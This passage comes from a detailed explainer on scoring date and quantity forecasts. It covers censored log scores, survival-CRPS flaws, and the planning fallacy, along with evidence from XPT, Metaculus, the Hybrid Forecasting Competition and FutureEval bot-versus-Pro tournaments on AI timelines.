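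The evaluator has to choose in advance which forecast to score, such as the one in effect a month after the question opened. Scoring the last forecast before each event would make the forecasters look more accurate than they are.

### Scoring an event that hasn't happened

Counting turns a date question into a deadline question and leaves out how early or late each event was. Survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event such as a patient's death, has scores that also use the dates.

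If the event happened at time t, the right-censored log score is ln(f(t)), where f is the forecast's probability density. If the event was still pending at the cutoff c, the score is ln(1 − F(c)), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. In the example, each event still pending at year three scores ln(0.74) = −0.30.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives this and several other scores from the principle that the forecast should be censored in the same way as the data. The evaluator leaves the forecast unchanged up to the cutoff, assigns all later probability to a single outcome, "not yet", and then applies an ordinary proper score.

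Some other scores fail to encourage honesty. The survival-CRPS, which Avati and colleagues proposed in 2020, is

∫₀ʸ F(s)² ds + δ ∫ᵧ^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds,

where y is the event's date or the cutoff, whichever comes first, and δ is 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it hasn't. The first part penalises probability placed too early. The second penalises probability placed too late, but it applies only to events that have happened, and it runs on past the cutoff to infinity. A forecaster can avoid most of that second penalty by claiming that anything still pending at the cutoff will happen immediately afterwards.

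Stopping the second integral at the cutoff removes this incentive. The table shows three forecasters' expected scores per question at year three. The honest forecaster gives the correct distribution. The hasty one gives an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.4 years, which fits the resolved events best. The third matches the honest forecast for the first three years and puts the remaining 74% of the probability just after the cutoff.

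| Score | Honest | Hasty | All the rest just after year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, resolved events only (higher is better) | −2.45 | −1.35 | −2.45 |
| Right-censored log score (higher is better) | −0.86 | −1.91 | −0.86 |
| Survival-CRPS (lower is better) | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| CRPS stopped at year three (lower is better) | 0.34 | 1.02 | 0.34 |

The hasty forecaster scores best if pending events are left out. The survival-CRPS ranks the honest forecaster last. The right-censored log score and the stopped CRPS both rank the honest forecaster above the hasty one, but they can't distinguish the honest forecaster from the third, because the first three years contain no evidence about later years. Jonkers and colleagues make the general point that a censored score can identify the true distribution only over the period that the data cover.

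### What survival analysis has proved

The right-censored log score has the strongest support. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) proves that a version of it is strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution gets the best expected score. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) proves the same under a different definition, which averages over everything an evaluator can observe. It also gives counterexamples showing that the survival-CRPS is not proper, as *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) had already argued.

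The integrated Brier score combines the Brier scores for a series of deadlines, so it is the same as the stopped CRPS from the table if every question has the same known cutoff. Dividing this score by the three years gives the honest forecaster an average Brier score of 0.11.

Medical studies have to adjust this score because patients leave at different times. The usual method gives extra weight to the patients who remain. If half of the patients have left by year two, each remaining patient counts double. The adjusted score is proper if leaving is unrelated to when the event happens and to the patient's characteristics, but it may not be otherwise.

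Zobolas and colleagues found a further failure that occurs even with perfect weights. It arises when some events never happen and some cases also never get a censoring date. Let S be the true probability that an event is still pending at the deadline, G the probability that a case is still under observation then, and ε the share of cases with neither an event nor a censoring date. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is then

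(S − ε/G) / (1 − ε/G)

instead of S. If S is 70%, G is 80% and ε is 8%, the best answer is 67%. At a later deadline with S at 40% and G at 50%, it is 29%. Forecasters therefore gain by saying that events will come sooner than they believe, and they gain more at late deadlines. The right-censored log score can fail for the same reason.

The lost cases cause this bias, so a forecasting platform should be able to avoid it. An organiser can choose a cutoff date and record every question still open then as "not yet", which gives them all a censoring date. Annulled questions would still need care. If a benchmark's owners retire it because AI has nearly solved it, an annulled question about when AI will reach 95% on it would probably have resolved early. Treating that question like any other pending one would favour forecasters who expected a late date.

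The weights also should not be calculated from the forecasts. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, a wrong distribution sometimes scored better than the true one when the weights were recalculated from each forecast, but not when they were fixed in advance.

Both main scores need a fair amount of data, and Zobolas and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 cases. In their simulations, the censored log score separated good forecasts from bad ones well, while the Brier score for a single late deadline did poorly. For the integrated Brier score, they suggest leaving out the latest deadlines, where few cases remain.

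They also advise against reading much into the absolute level of the log score, which depends on how many events are pending and on the unit of time. Changing the unit from years to days lowers the score of each resolved event by ln(365), or about 5.9, but doesn't change the scores of pending events.

### Events that may never happen

Some events will never happen, and a date forecast has to allow for that. One solution is to ask how likely the event is to happen at all, and then when it will happen if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers of this kind. For one development, experts gave a median date of 2050 if it happens at all, with a 25% quantile of 2039 and a 75% quantile of 2065. Superforecasters gave an 80% probability that it would ever happen, similar to the experts' figure, and a median date of 2047.

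A reader who sees only "median 2047" might think that superforecasters consider the event as likely as not by then. The actual probability is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If the experts' probability was also about 80%, they would reach 50% only at the 62.5% quantile of their conditional distribution, probably in the late 2050s. (These are rough figures, because medians taken across a group don't have to multiply neatly.)

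Early results give little evidence of whether events that haven't happened yet will happen late or never. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 events a 60% chance of ever happening, with an average wait of ten years for those that do. A second forecaster is certain that all of them will happen but expects an average wait of about 18 years. Both expect about 16 events in the first three years. Over 30 years, the first expects 57 events and the second expects 82. A good three-year record therefore can't show which forecaster is right about the long run.

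### Ranges that end too soon

Forecasting platforms usually group "never" with "after the end of the range". Metaculus' question about large language models, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, had a range ending on January 1, 2030. Its 15 forecasters had a combined median of November 21, 2025 and put a 7.1% probability beyond the end of the range. A forecaster who expected it to happen in 2031 would have entered the same forecast as one who expected it never to happen. The open-source version of the question had a range running to the end of 2099, and its 286 forecasters put only a 0.7% probability beyond that.

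A short range is most misleading when the event is likely to fall outside it. With the ten-year exponential forecast and a five-year range, 61% of the probability lies beyond the end of the range, so the true median of 6.9 years can't appear on the curve. A reader who ignores that 61% and takes the median of the part inside the range gets 2.2 years.

An 80-year range leaves room for late dates but makes a flat baseline very easy to beat, as earlier examples showed. An organiser who asked separately for the probability of "never" could choose a long range without confusing "never" with a late date.

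### Evidence on the direction of errors

Nobody appears to have published a platform-wide analysis of date questions in 2025 or 2026. Charles Dillon's comparison of question types on Metaculus includes only 41 date questions. Yuan and colleagues collected 139, but all of them had resolved. Even a much larger analysis would contain too many early events unless it included open questions. The available evidence comes from psychology experiments and a few forecasts about AI.

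The planning fallacy, a term Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects took longer. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even their estimates of how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days.

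The same researchers later asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project, which is a date question with three quantiles. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. Censoring can't explain this result, because counting students who never finished would, if anything, lower these percentages.

These studies are a poor guide to events the forecaster doesn't control. The students were predicting their own work, and they tended to imagine a plan going smoothly instead of thinking about how long earlier projects had taken. In the 1994 experiments, observers who predicted how long someone else would take did not underestimate the time. A person forecasting when a stranger's AI system will pass a test is closer to those observers, while an AI company announcing the date of its own next model is closer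 to the students.

### The Olympiad question

Forecasters also sometimes expect events too late, as in a well-known error about AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

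According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that the tournament asked for five quantiles on such questions, from 5% to 95%. The outcome therefore came earlier than the superforecasters' 90% range but within the experts'. The 2.3% is only approximate, because it lies below the lowest quantile forecasters had to state.

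The Olympiad result is also misleading on its own, because a date question asked in 2022 could have an answer by 2025 only if the event happened within three years. If the events in 40 unrelated date questions each had a 2.3% chance of happening that early, at least one would do so about 61% of the time, and it would get the most attention. A fair test would cover all the tournament's date questions, including those whose events hadn't happened.

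The tournament's three AI benchmark questions are better evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress. The results also beat the forecasts, and the questions resolved on fixed dates whatever the scores were, so early events were not more likely to be counted. Superforecasters had given the three benchmark results and the Olympiad result an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The four results may well have one cause, but selection can't explain why the benchmark results beat the forecasts, as the Olympiad result did.

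The tournament also asked when an "advanced AI" would exist. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians and 90% ranges:

| Group | Forecasters | Median | 90% range |
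|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| Experts on AI | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute lists this question among those it will look at in 2030. The superforecasters gave more than a 95% chance that no such system would exist by then, so they will learn very little if none does, but the result will count heavily against them if one does. Long-range date forecasts are often lopsided in this way in their first years, which is a reason to keep scoring them after the first surprises.

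Because the answers to its long-run questions could be decades away, the tournament used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasters on those questions. Under this method, people do well by predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives forecasters an incentive now, but superforecasters can all score well while making the same mistake, such as expecting a milestone ten years later than it happens.

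### How forecasts for advanced AI have moved

Published dates for advanced AI are hard to compare because each depends on how advanced AI is defined. One group of superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2060, but only a 13% chance that AI would be able to cheaply replace human labour, or transform the economy as profoundly, by 2070. They gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Surveys also disagree partly because some fix the year and ask for a probability, while others fix the probability and ask for a year.

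Readers can confuse a forecast's most likely year with its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many readers took that as the date the forecasters expected. The forecasters later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two differ whenever a distribution has a long tail of late dates. For example, a lognormal curve starting in January 2025 can have a median at the beginning of 2030 and still peak in the second half of 2027.

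The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has revised its forecasts several times since:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors expect it to arrive in 2027 |

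The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an Automated Coder as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second milestone is harder to reach, so the rows for different milestones don't belong on one trend line.

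Forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at the 65% pace they had measured, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported slightly shorter timelines and more confidence in their methods.

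The large revision came less than three months later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model-based forecast. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

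A surprise that large within three months suggests that the August model was too precise as well as too slow. But the speed-up is an estimate, not a resolved outcome. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3, in which case the part due to AI would be well below 1.7.

The group's new methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods extrapolate from overlapping evidence about the same recent acceleration, so their fairly close agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods would be. If that acceleration was temporary, most of the dates are too early.

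A forecaster who moves a date has not necessarily made a bad forecast. In the exponential example, the forecaster's initial median is 6.9 years. If the event is still pending after three years, the correct median moves to year 9.9. An observer who saw only the pending questions would see the forecaster postpone the date repeatedly, even though every forecast was correct.

It is better to track the probability of the event by a fixed date. In the example, the probability of the event by year 6.9 starts at 50%. Three years later it is 100% for the 26% of events that have happened and 32.5% for the rest. The average is still 50%, as it must be for a calibrated forecaster. If a forecaster's probability for the same event by the same date keeps rising, the forecaster is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence. Three revisions towards earlier dates in 2026 fit this pattern, but three is a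 small number.

The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments do slow AI development in 2027, the date a Superhuman AI Researcher would otherwise have arrived will be censored, meaning it can't be observed. The censoring probably wouldn't be independent of that date, since a slowdown is most likely when people think such a system is close. Counting the forecast as a miss would be unfair, and dropping it would remove a case in which the forecasters may have been nearly right.

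## What happens when the same forecasters answer several question types

Scoring the same forecasters on every question type helps show whether they do worse on some types than others. Few studies have done this, and they disagree. Charles Dillon found that Metaculus users were far too sure of their forecasts for AI-related quantities, while their confidence on binary questions was about right. Metaculus later reported that its users did better on continuous AI questions than on binary ones. Two tournaments have since compared question types, one for a system that combined people with statistical models and one for AI bots.

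None of these studies had forecasters answer questions about the same events in different formats, so any difference in accuracy between question types could be due to a difference in topics.

### Dillon's count of AI questions

In 2021 Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collected all 259 Metaculus questions about AI. Dillon scored the Community Prediction as it stood a quarter of the way through each question's life, to avoid crediting the crowd for forecasts made after the answer was obvious.

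Only 7 of the 41 date questions had resolved. Six of those events came earlier than forecast, five of them before the crowd's 25% quantile. Right-censoring makes such a result likely even for a perfect forecaster, so Dillon also looked at the probability the crowd had given each of the 41 questions of resolving by then. The expected numbers below are the number of questions in each probability group multiplied by the lowest and highest probabilities in that group.

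| Crowd's chance of resolving by then | Questions | Expected to resolve | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The total of 7 is near the bottom of the possible range, so if the crowd was wrong, it probably expected events too soon. The seven resolved questions alone suggest that it expected them too late.

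The evidence is thin, though. Of the 11 questions to which the crowd gave at least a 25% chance, 4 resolved. If the crowd's probabilities were in the middle of each group and the questions were independent, the chance of 4 or fewer resolving would be about 3%. But according to comments on one of the unresolved questions in the top group, it perhaps should have resolved already. Counting it makes the total 5, and the chance of 5 or fewer is 12%, which isn't very surprising.

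The result for quantity questions was much clearer. Dillon found 16 resolved questions with an obvious bearing on the speed or safety of AI progress. Half resolved on the faster or less safe side of the crowd's forecast and half on the slower or safer side, so the crowd had no consistent bias. But only 2 of the 16 outcomes fell within the crowd's middle 50% range, when about 8 should have. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would get a result that bad only about once in 480 attempts.

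Both hits came on questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year, a number that usually follows a steady trend. Other questions depended on several things at once. One asked how many machines would reach a certain speed on Graph500, a supercomputer benchmark, so forecasters had to predict both the hardware and whether people would keep using the benchmark. On another question, the result fell far outside expectations because bitcoin mining pushed up the price of graphics chips.

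Dillon used 41 binary questions that asked whether some development would occur by a certain date. The crowd's Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly what a perfectly calibrated crowd would expect from the same probabilities. But only 11 of the developments happened, while the crowd's median forecasts implied about 17. Dillon calculated that, if the median forecasts were right, there was a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer, again assuming independent questions. The more sceptical forecasts at the 25th percentile of users implied about 14 developments and a 25% chance of 11 or fewer.

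The crowd's score matched perfect calibration even though it expected 50% more events than occurred. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a crowd gives ten events a 30% chance and two happen, and gives ten others a 70% chance and six happen. Its Brier score is 0.17 on the first ten and 0.25 on the others, which averages to 0.21, the same score a calibrated crowd would expect with those probabilities. Because fewer events happened than forecast, the score was 0.04 better than expected on the unlikely events, where the crowd leaned towards no, and 0.04 worse on the likely ones, where it leaned towards yes.

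A score of 0.203 also does not show much skill. Always forecasting 27%, the share of developments that happened, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196, although nobody knew that share in advance.

Dillon found weak evidence that the crowd expected AI developments too soon, and concluded that it was particularly overconfident on quantity questions, which suggested that these were harder. The evidence of overconfidence is good for those 16 questions. The claim about difficulty is shakier, because Dillon measured coverage on quantity questions and Brier scores on yes-or-no questions, and the two measures can't be compared.

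The time horizons may also have differed. The binary questions all ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days. A quarter of the way through, the outcome of a 77-day question is about two months away, while the outcome of a four-year question is three years away.

Some of the data were also missing. The writer of many unresolved AI questions told Dillon that up to 40 overdue ones would get answers within weeks, but 18 months later they still had none. Because the samples were only 16 and 41, those answers could have changed the results a lot.

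### Metaculus's claim about continuous questions

Two years later, Metaculus analysed its own forecasts on 64 resolved binary questions and 88 resolved continuous questions about AI. It scored both the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gives more weight to more skilled forecasters and also extremises forecasts (makes them more confident). The skill scores in the last two rows show the improvement over the know-nothing baseline.

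| | Binary (Brier score) | Continuous (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |
| Skill of Community Prediction | 17% | 44% |
| Skill of Metaculus Prediction | 27% | 40% |

Metaculus concluded that forecasters performed better on continuous questions. Different baselines exaggerate the gap in raw scores, but the Community Prediction still did better on continuous questions after adjustment for the baselines, with a skill of 44% compared with 17%.

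This doesn't prove that the crowd knew more about the subjects of the continuous questions. Consider a calibrated forecaster who gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17 points on a range of 0 to 100. The expected CRPS on the rescaled range is 0.096, exactly the Community Prediction's score. Now suppose that a question writer takes the same quantity and asks whether it will be above some threshold:

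| Threshold's distance from the forecaster's median | Expected Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.25 | 0% |
| 9.3 points | 0.207 | 17% |
| 20 points | 0.105 | 58% |
| 30 points | 0.037 | 85% |

If the question writer puts the threshold 9.3 points from the median, this forecaster matches both of Metaculus's results, scoring 0.207 on the binary question and 0.096 on the continuous one. The same knowledge can therefore produce a skill score of 17% on the binary question and 44% on the continuous one. Question writers tend to choose thresholds and deadlines that people disagree about, which would lower the binary skill score in this way.

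Metaculus also tested whether luck could explain the results. It resampled the continuous questions many times and found less than a 0.1% chance of a score as bad as the flat curve's, which is good evidence that the crowd beat a flat curve on those questions. For the binary questions, it simulated outcomes on the assumption that the crowd's probabilities were right, and even then the crowd would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Neither simulation tested whether the crowd was better at continuous questions than at binary ones.

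The two crowds also weren't quite the same. The binary questions drew 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, about five each, while the continuous questions drew 13,683 from 1,114 users, about twelve each. The smaller group may well have contained more of the dedicated forecasters, in which case the continuous questions had a better crowd.

Another problem is that Metaculus pooled dates with quantities. Its example of an important continuous question asked when developers would announce the first general AI system. All the scored questions had resolved, so the date questions would tend to be ones whose events came early, and a date question with a long range can produce a very high skill score. Suppose the range is 80 years, the forecast is an exponential with a mean of ten years, and the event happens just before the end of year three. The forecast has a CRPS of 0.035 and the flat curve has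 0.297, so the skill is 88%. But the same forecast gave only a 26% chance that the event would happen within three years. On that deadline question, its Brier score would be 0.55, more than twice the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

Most outcomes can't have been near one end of the range, because the flat curve's average score would then have been close to 0.333, not 0.172. But without separate figures for dates and quantities, there's no way to tell how much of the 44% came from each.

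### How both findings can be true

Dillon thought the crowd was worst at quantities, while Metaculus thought it was better at continuous questions than binary ones. The samples differed, since Metaculus had more questions and included the AI Progress tournament. Metaculus also averaged scores over the time each question was open, including the period close to resolution, while Dillon took one early forecast. But even the same crowd answering the same questions could produce both findings.

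Suppose a crowd's medians miss the outcome by amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14 points, again on a range of 0 to 100. A well-calibrated forecast would have the same standard deviation, but the crowd submits curves with a standard deviation of only 3.3 points. Its middle 50% ranges then contain the outcome one time in eight, the same rate as Dillon's 2 out of 16. Its average CRPS is 0.096, the same as Metaculus's result.

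A crowd can be so overconfident about quantities that its ranges miss seven times out of eight and still beat a flat curve by 44%, because its medians are much closer to the outcomes than most of a flat curve's probability is. If its curves were the right width, its CRPS would improve by only about a fifth, to 0.079.

So Dillon's and Metaculus's results don't contradict each other. The CRPS is somewhat reassuring for someone who only needs a rough central estimate, but the coverage matters more to someone planning for outcomes outside the crowd's range, at least for AI questions of that period.

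Metaculus itself described Dillon's work as complementary, and said that too few questions had resolved since then to tell whether Dillon's conclusions still held.

### Why extremising helped one type and hurt the other

Comparing the two Metaculus aggregates is more informative than comparing question types, because both aggregates cover the same questions. The Metaculus Prediction scored 12% better than the Community Prediction on binary questions (0.182 versus 0.207) but 7% worse on continuous questions (0.103 versus 0.096).

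Extremising binary forecasts, which means moving them closer to 0% or 100%, can correct for evidence that forecasters don't share. If several people each know a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, each might say 60%, but someone who knew all of it would give a higher probability. If events that the crowd puts at 60% happen 70% of the time, moving the forecast to 70% improves the expected Brier score from 0.22 to 0.21.

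For a distribution, extremising means making the curve narrower, which reduces accuracy if the curve is already too narrow. Suppose a crowd's curve is centred correctly on average but has half the standard deviation it should have. Narrowing it by another 30% worsens the expected CRPS by about 6%, close to the 7% in Metaculus's data.

The comparison doesn't isolate extremising, however, because the Metaculus Prediction also weights forecasters by their past performance. A good record, much of it on binary questions, may be less useful for identifying people who are good at forecasting probability distributions. Either way, a correction that works on binary questions needs a separate test on quantity questions before anyone applies it to them.

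A correction can help more with one question format than another, even when the formats are fairly similar. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that logistic recalibration improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on binary questions but by only 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, the agency that sponsored ACE, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether statistical models could help human forecasters. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe the round from April to November 2019, in which their system, SAGE, combined human and model forecasts on 398 questions. IARPA's evaluation team ran a control group without the models.

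The competition comes closer than Metaculus to having the same people answer every question. It paid participants $20 a week to make at least five forecasts. SAGE's 547 participants made an average of 134 forecasts each, so most of them must have answered many different questions. But they could choose which questions to answer, and for some participants a recommendation system moved questions that suited their skills to the top of the list.

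There were 205 binary questions, 154 with ordered answers and 39 with unordered answers, such as a list of candidates. The quantity questions, including one about the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019, were among those with ordered answers. Participants divided 100% between at most five options instead of drawing a curve or choosing a range, so the question writer had already decided which values were plausible.

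Raw scores from these formats aren't comparable. On the competition's doubled Brier scale, a forecaster who knows nothing and spreads the probability evenly gets 0.50 with two options and 0.80 with five unordered ones. If the five options are ordered and equally likely, the same forecast averages 0.40 under the ordered version of the score.

To get around this, Benjamin and colleagues standardised the Brier scores within each question by subtracting the average score of all responses and dividing by the standard deviation. A negative result means the forecast was better than the average response. SAGE did best on binary questions, averaging −0.107, and worst on questions with unordered answers, averaging 0.180, so its average on ordered questions must be between the two.

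These numbers can't show that binary questions are easier, because standardising removes the difficulty of each question. Suppose the average response to a binary question scores 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and SAGE scores 0.28. Its standardised score is −0.2. On an unordered question, suppose the average response scores 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and SAGE scores 0.06. Its standardised score is +0.2. SAGE's standardised score is better (lower) on the binary question, even though its forecast there was much further from the truth.

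SAGE had a bigger advantage over the typical response on binary questions than on unordered ones. The format might be the reason, or SAGE's models and methods might have suited the subjects that question writers put in binary form.

The difference may also be partly due to chance. The standardised scores had standard deviations of 1.10 for binary questions and 0.97 for unordered ones. If these figures describe the variation between questions, the gap of 0.287 has a standard error of about 0.17, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. However, Benjamin and colleagues described the differences between formats as consistent, and found no consistent differences by topic, region or duration.

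Whether data was available probably mattered more than the format of the answer. About 45% of the questions matched a clear time series, like a price or an interest rate, and for 177 questions some participants could see a chart of past values and a model's forecast. Seeing the forecasts helped skilled participants but not average ones. On questions with charts, skilled participants who saw a model's forecast had a standardised score of −0.618, compared with −0.545 for those in the control group (lower is better).

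The best version of SAGE gave a model the same weight as eight average forecasters on time-series questions and four on the others, where the models were less sophisticated. People and models tended to do well on different questions. The scores of the best model and the best human-only aggregate had a correlation of only 0.3, which is a good reason to combine human and model forecasts.

The competition also supports the earlier point about extremising, because the best method for combining people's forecasts was the one that extremised less, particularly at the start of the season. Overall, the best official version of SAGE scored about 10% better than the best control method, but most of that improvement came from having more forecasters and a better way of combining their forecasts, rather than from the models.

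### AI bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus has compared AI bots with people on several question types since 2025. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of the ten best bots competes against a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, whom Metaculus picks for their track records and clear reasoning. Metaculus chooses the bot team using questions that the Pros don't answer, so bots can't qualify through luck on the questions used to compare the teams.

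Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the bots' head-to-head scores by question type for two seasons. Negative scores mean the Pros did better. The margins in the last column are rough estimates for spring 2026 that assume scores vary as much within each question type as they do overall.

| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 | Rough 95% margin |
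|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 | −2.5 | 63 | ±4.6 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 | 21 | ±8.3 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 | 9 | ±14 |
| All | −20.0 | −1.25 | 99 | ±3.6 |

(The 99 also include six numeric questions with discrete outcomes, such as a whole number of aircraft.)

In 2025 the bots scored worse than the Pros on every question type. Their binary score of −14.8 corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 14% less probability than the Pros did. Their numeric score of −23.2 is in different units. Metaculus halves its Peer scores on continuous questions. If it also halved this score, the bots typically gave the true value about 37% less probability density than the Pros did, and if it didn't, about 21% less. Either way, the gap was larger on numeric questions than on binary ones.

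By spring 2026 the bots were slightly ahead on numeric questions and slightly behind on the rest. The data are far too limited to show that AI systems have become better at quantities than at yes-or-no questions. The numeric and binary scores differ by 6 points, with a standard error of about 4.6. To detect a true difference of that size reliably, Metaculus would need about 145 questions of each type, more than five seasons' worth of numeric questions at the spring rate. Metaculus warns readers not to give these comparisons much credence, and it gave no confidence interval for the numeric questions because the scores weren't close enough to a bell curve.

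A single question could have produced the bots' lead. An average of +3.5 over 21 questions is a total of 73 points. A team would get that many from one question by putting about four times as much density on the true value as its opponents did. This kind of explanation is more plausible given the results across all 99 questions, where the Pros beat the bots on 64% but the bots' wins tended to be bigger, so the averages were nearly equal.

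The Pros won 64% of the questions. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, the Pros would win a share that high less than 1% of the time. So the Pros were probably more accurate on a typical question, even though the average scores didn't differ significantly.

The improvement since 2025 is better supported than the lead. The numeric score rose by about 27 points and the binary score by 12. Scores varied more between questions in the second quarter of 2025, with a standard deviation of about 42 points compared with 18 in spring 2026. Even so, if that quarter had 25 numeric questions, the 27-point rise would be almost three times its standard error. The smaller variation in spring 2026 also suggests that bots and Pros now give similar forecasts on most questions, whatever the type.

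Multiple-choice questions are the bots' most consistent weakness. They were the worst type for bots in the first quarter of 2025, when Metaculus introduced them, in the next quarter, and in spring 2026. If the worst type were random each time, there would still be a one-in-nine chance of the same type coming last all three times. The order of binary and numeric questions differed between the 2025 quarter and spring 2026.

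### Differences in how the bots and Pros compete

Some features of the tournament favour bots on numeric questions for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. A bot submits its curve through software, point by point, while a person has to shape one on a screen. When a continuous question could only have a whole-number answer, some bot makers took advantage of this by putting all the probability on whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution".

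On a range of 0 to 50 with 200 steps, each step covers a quarter of a unit, so the trick of moving the probability onto one step per whole number can roughly quadruple the density at the true value. On Metaculus's halved scale, that adds 100 × ln(4)/2, or about 69 points, without any extra knowledge. This is almost as much as the bots' whole numeric lead in spring 2026. A technicality like this could easily put bots ahead, but it probably didn't in this case, because Metaculus converts such questions to a discrete format when it discovers the problem, and it left the discrete questions out of its numeric results.

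Metaculus's software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range. This prevents extremely low scores, and the site also stops people from making equally bad forecasts. But it means that bots aren't penalized for their very worst numeric forecasts, while they receive the full penalty for a binary forecast of 1% on something that happens.

Metaculus also combines forecasts differently by question type, taking the median of the team's probabilities for binary questions and averaging the distributions for numeric ones. Averaging widens the result when forecasters disagree, so a team of bots whose distributions are each too narrow could still produce a reasonably calibrated curve. The team's numeric score is therefore a poor guide to how well any one bot forecasts quantities.

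The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that time, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Forecasting later might help the bots most on questions about prices or other figures that change daily, which are often numeric.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an overall score of −0.26 for the bots, which is statistically indistinguishable from both zero and the spring result. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Bots and Pros could still have differed on individual question types, because the overall score is an average. With the same mix of questions as in spring, the bots would average −0.26 if they scored −2.5 on binary and multiple-choice questions and about +5.7 on numeric ones.

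### Testing AI systems on dates

FutureEval had no date questions in spring 2026. Its bots forecast the timing of events only through deadline questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15, 2026. Date questions don't suit a season of a few months, since most events worth asking about wouldn't happen before the season ended.

FOReCAst, a benchmark from Yuan and colleagues, tests language models on questions about dates as well as binary outcomes and quantities. But only 139 of its 2,246 questions (6%) are about dates, and the models tested were released in 2025 or earlier. Given how much the bots in FutureEval improved in a year, FOReCAst's results are weak evidence about current systems.

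Even with new models and many more questions, the benchmark would include only questions that have resolved, so a model that always expects events early, like the hasty forecaster in the earlier example, could still outscore a calibrated one. Worse, training a model on those questions would teach it to expect events too soon. Adding unresolved questions and scoring them as "not yet" would fix this, but the scores would then have to change whenever one of the events happened.

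A benchmark of old questions also favours models trained after the events, because their training data may include the answers. A fair test therefore has to use either older models or newer questions. Such a test is especially hard to design for date questions, because the new ones that resolve quickly give a biased sample.

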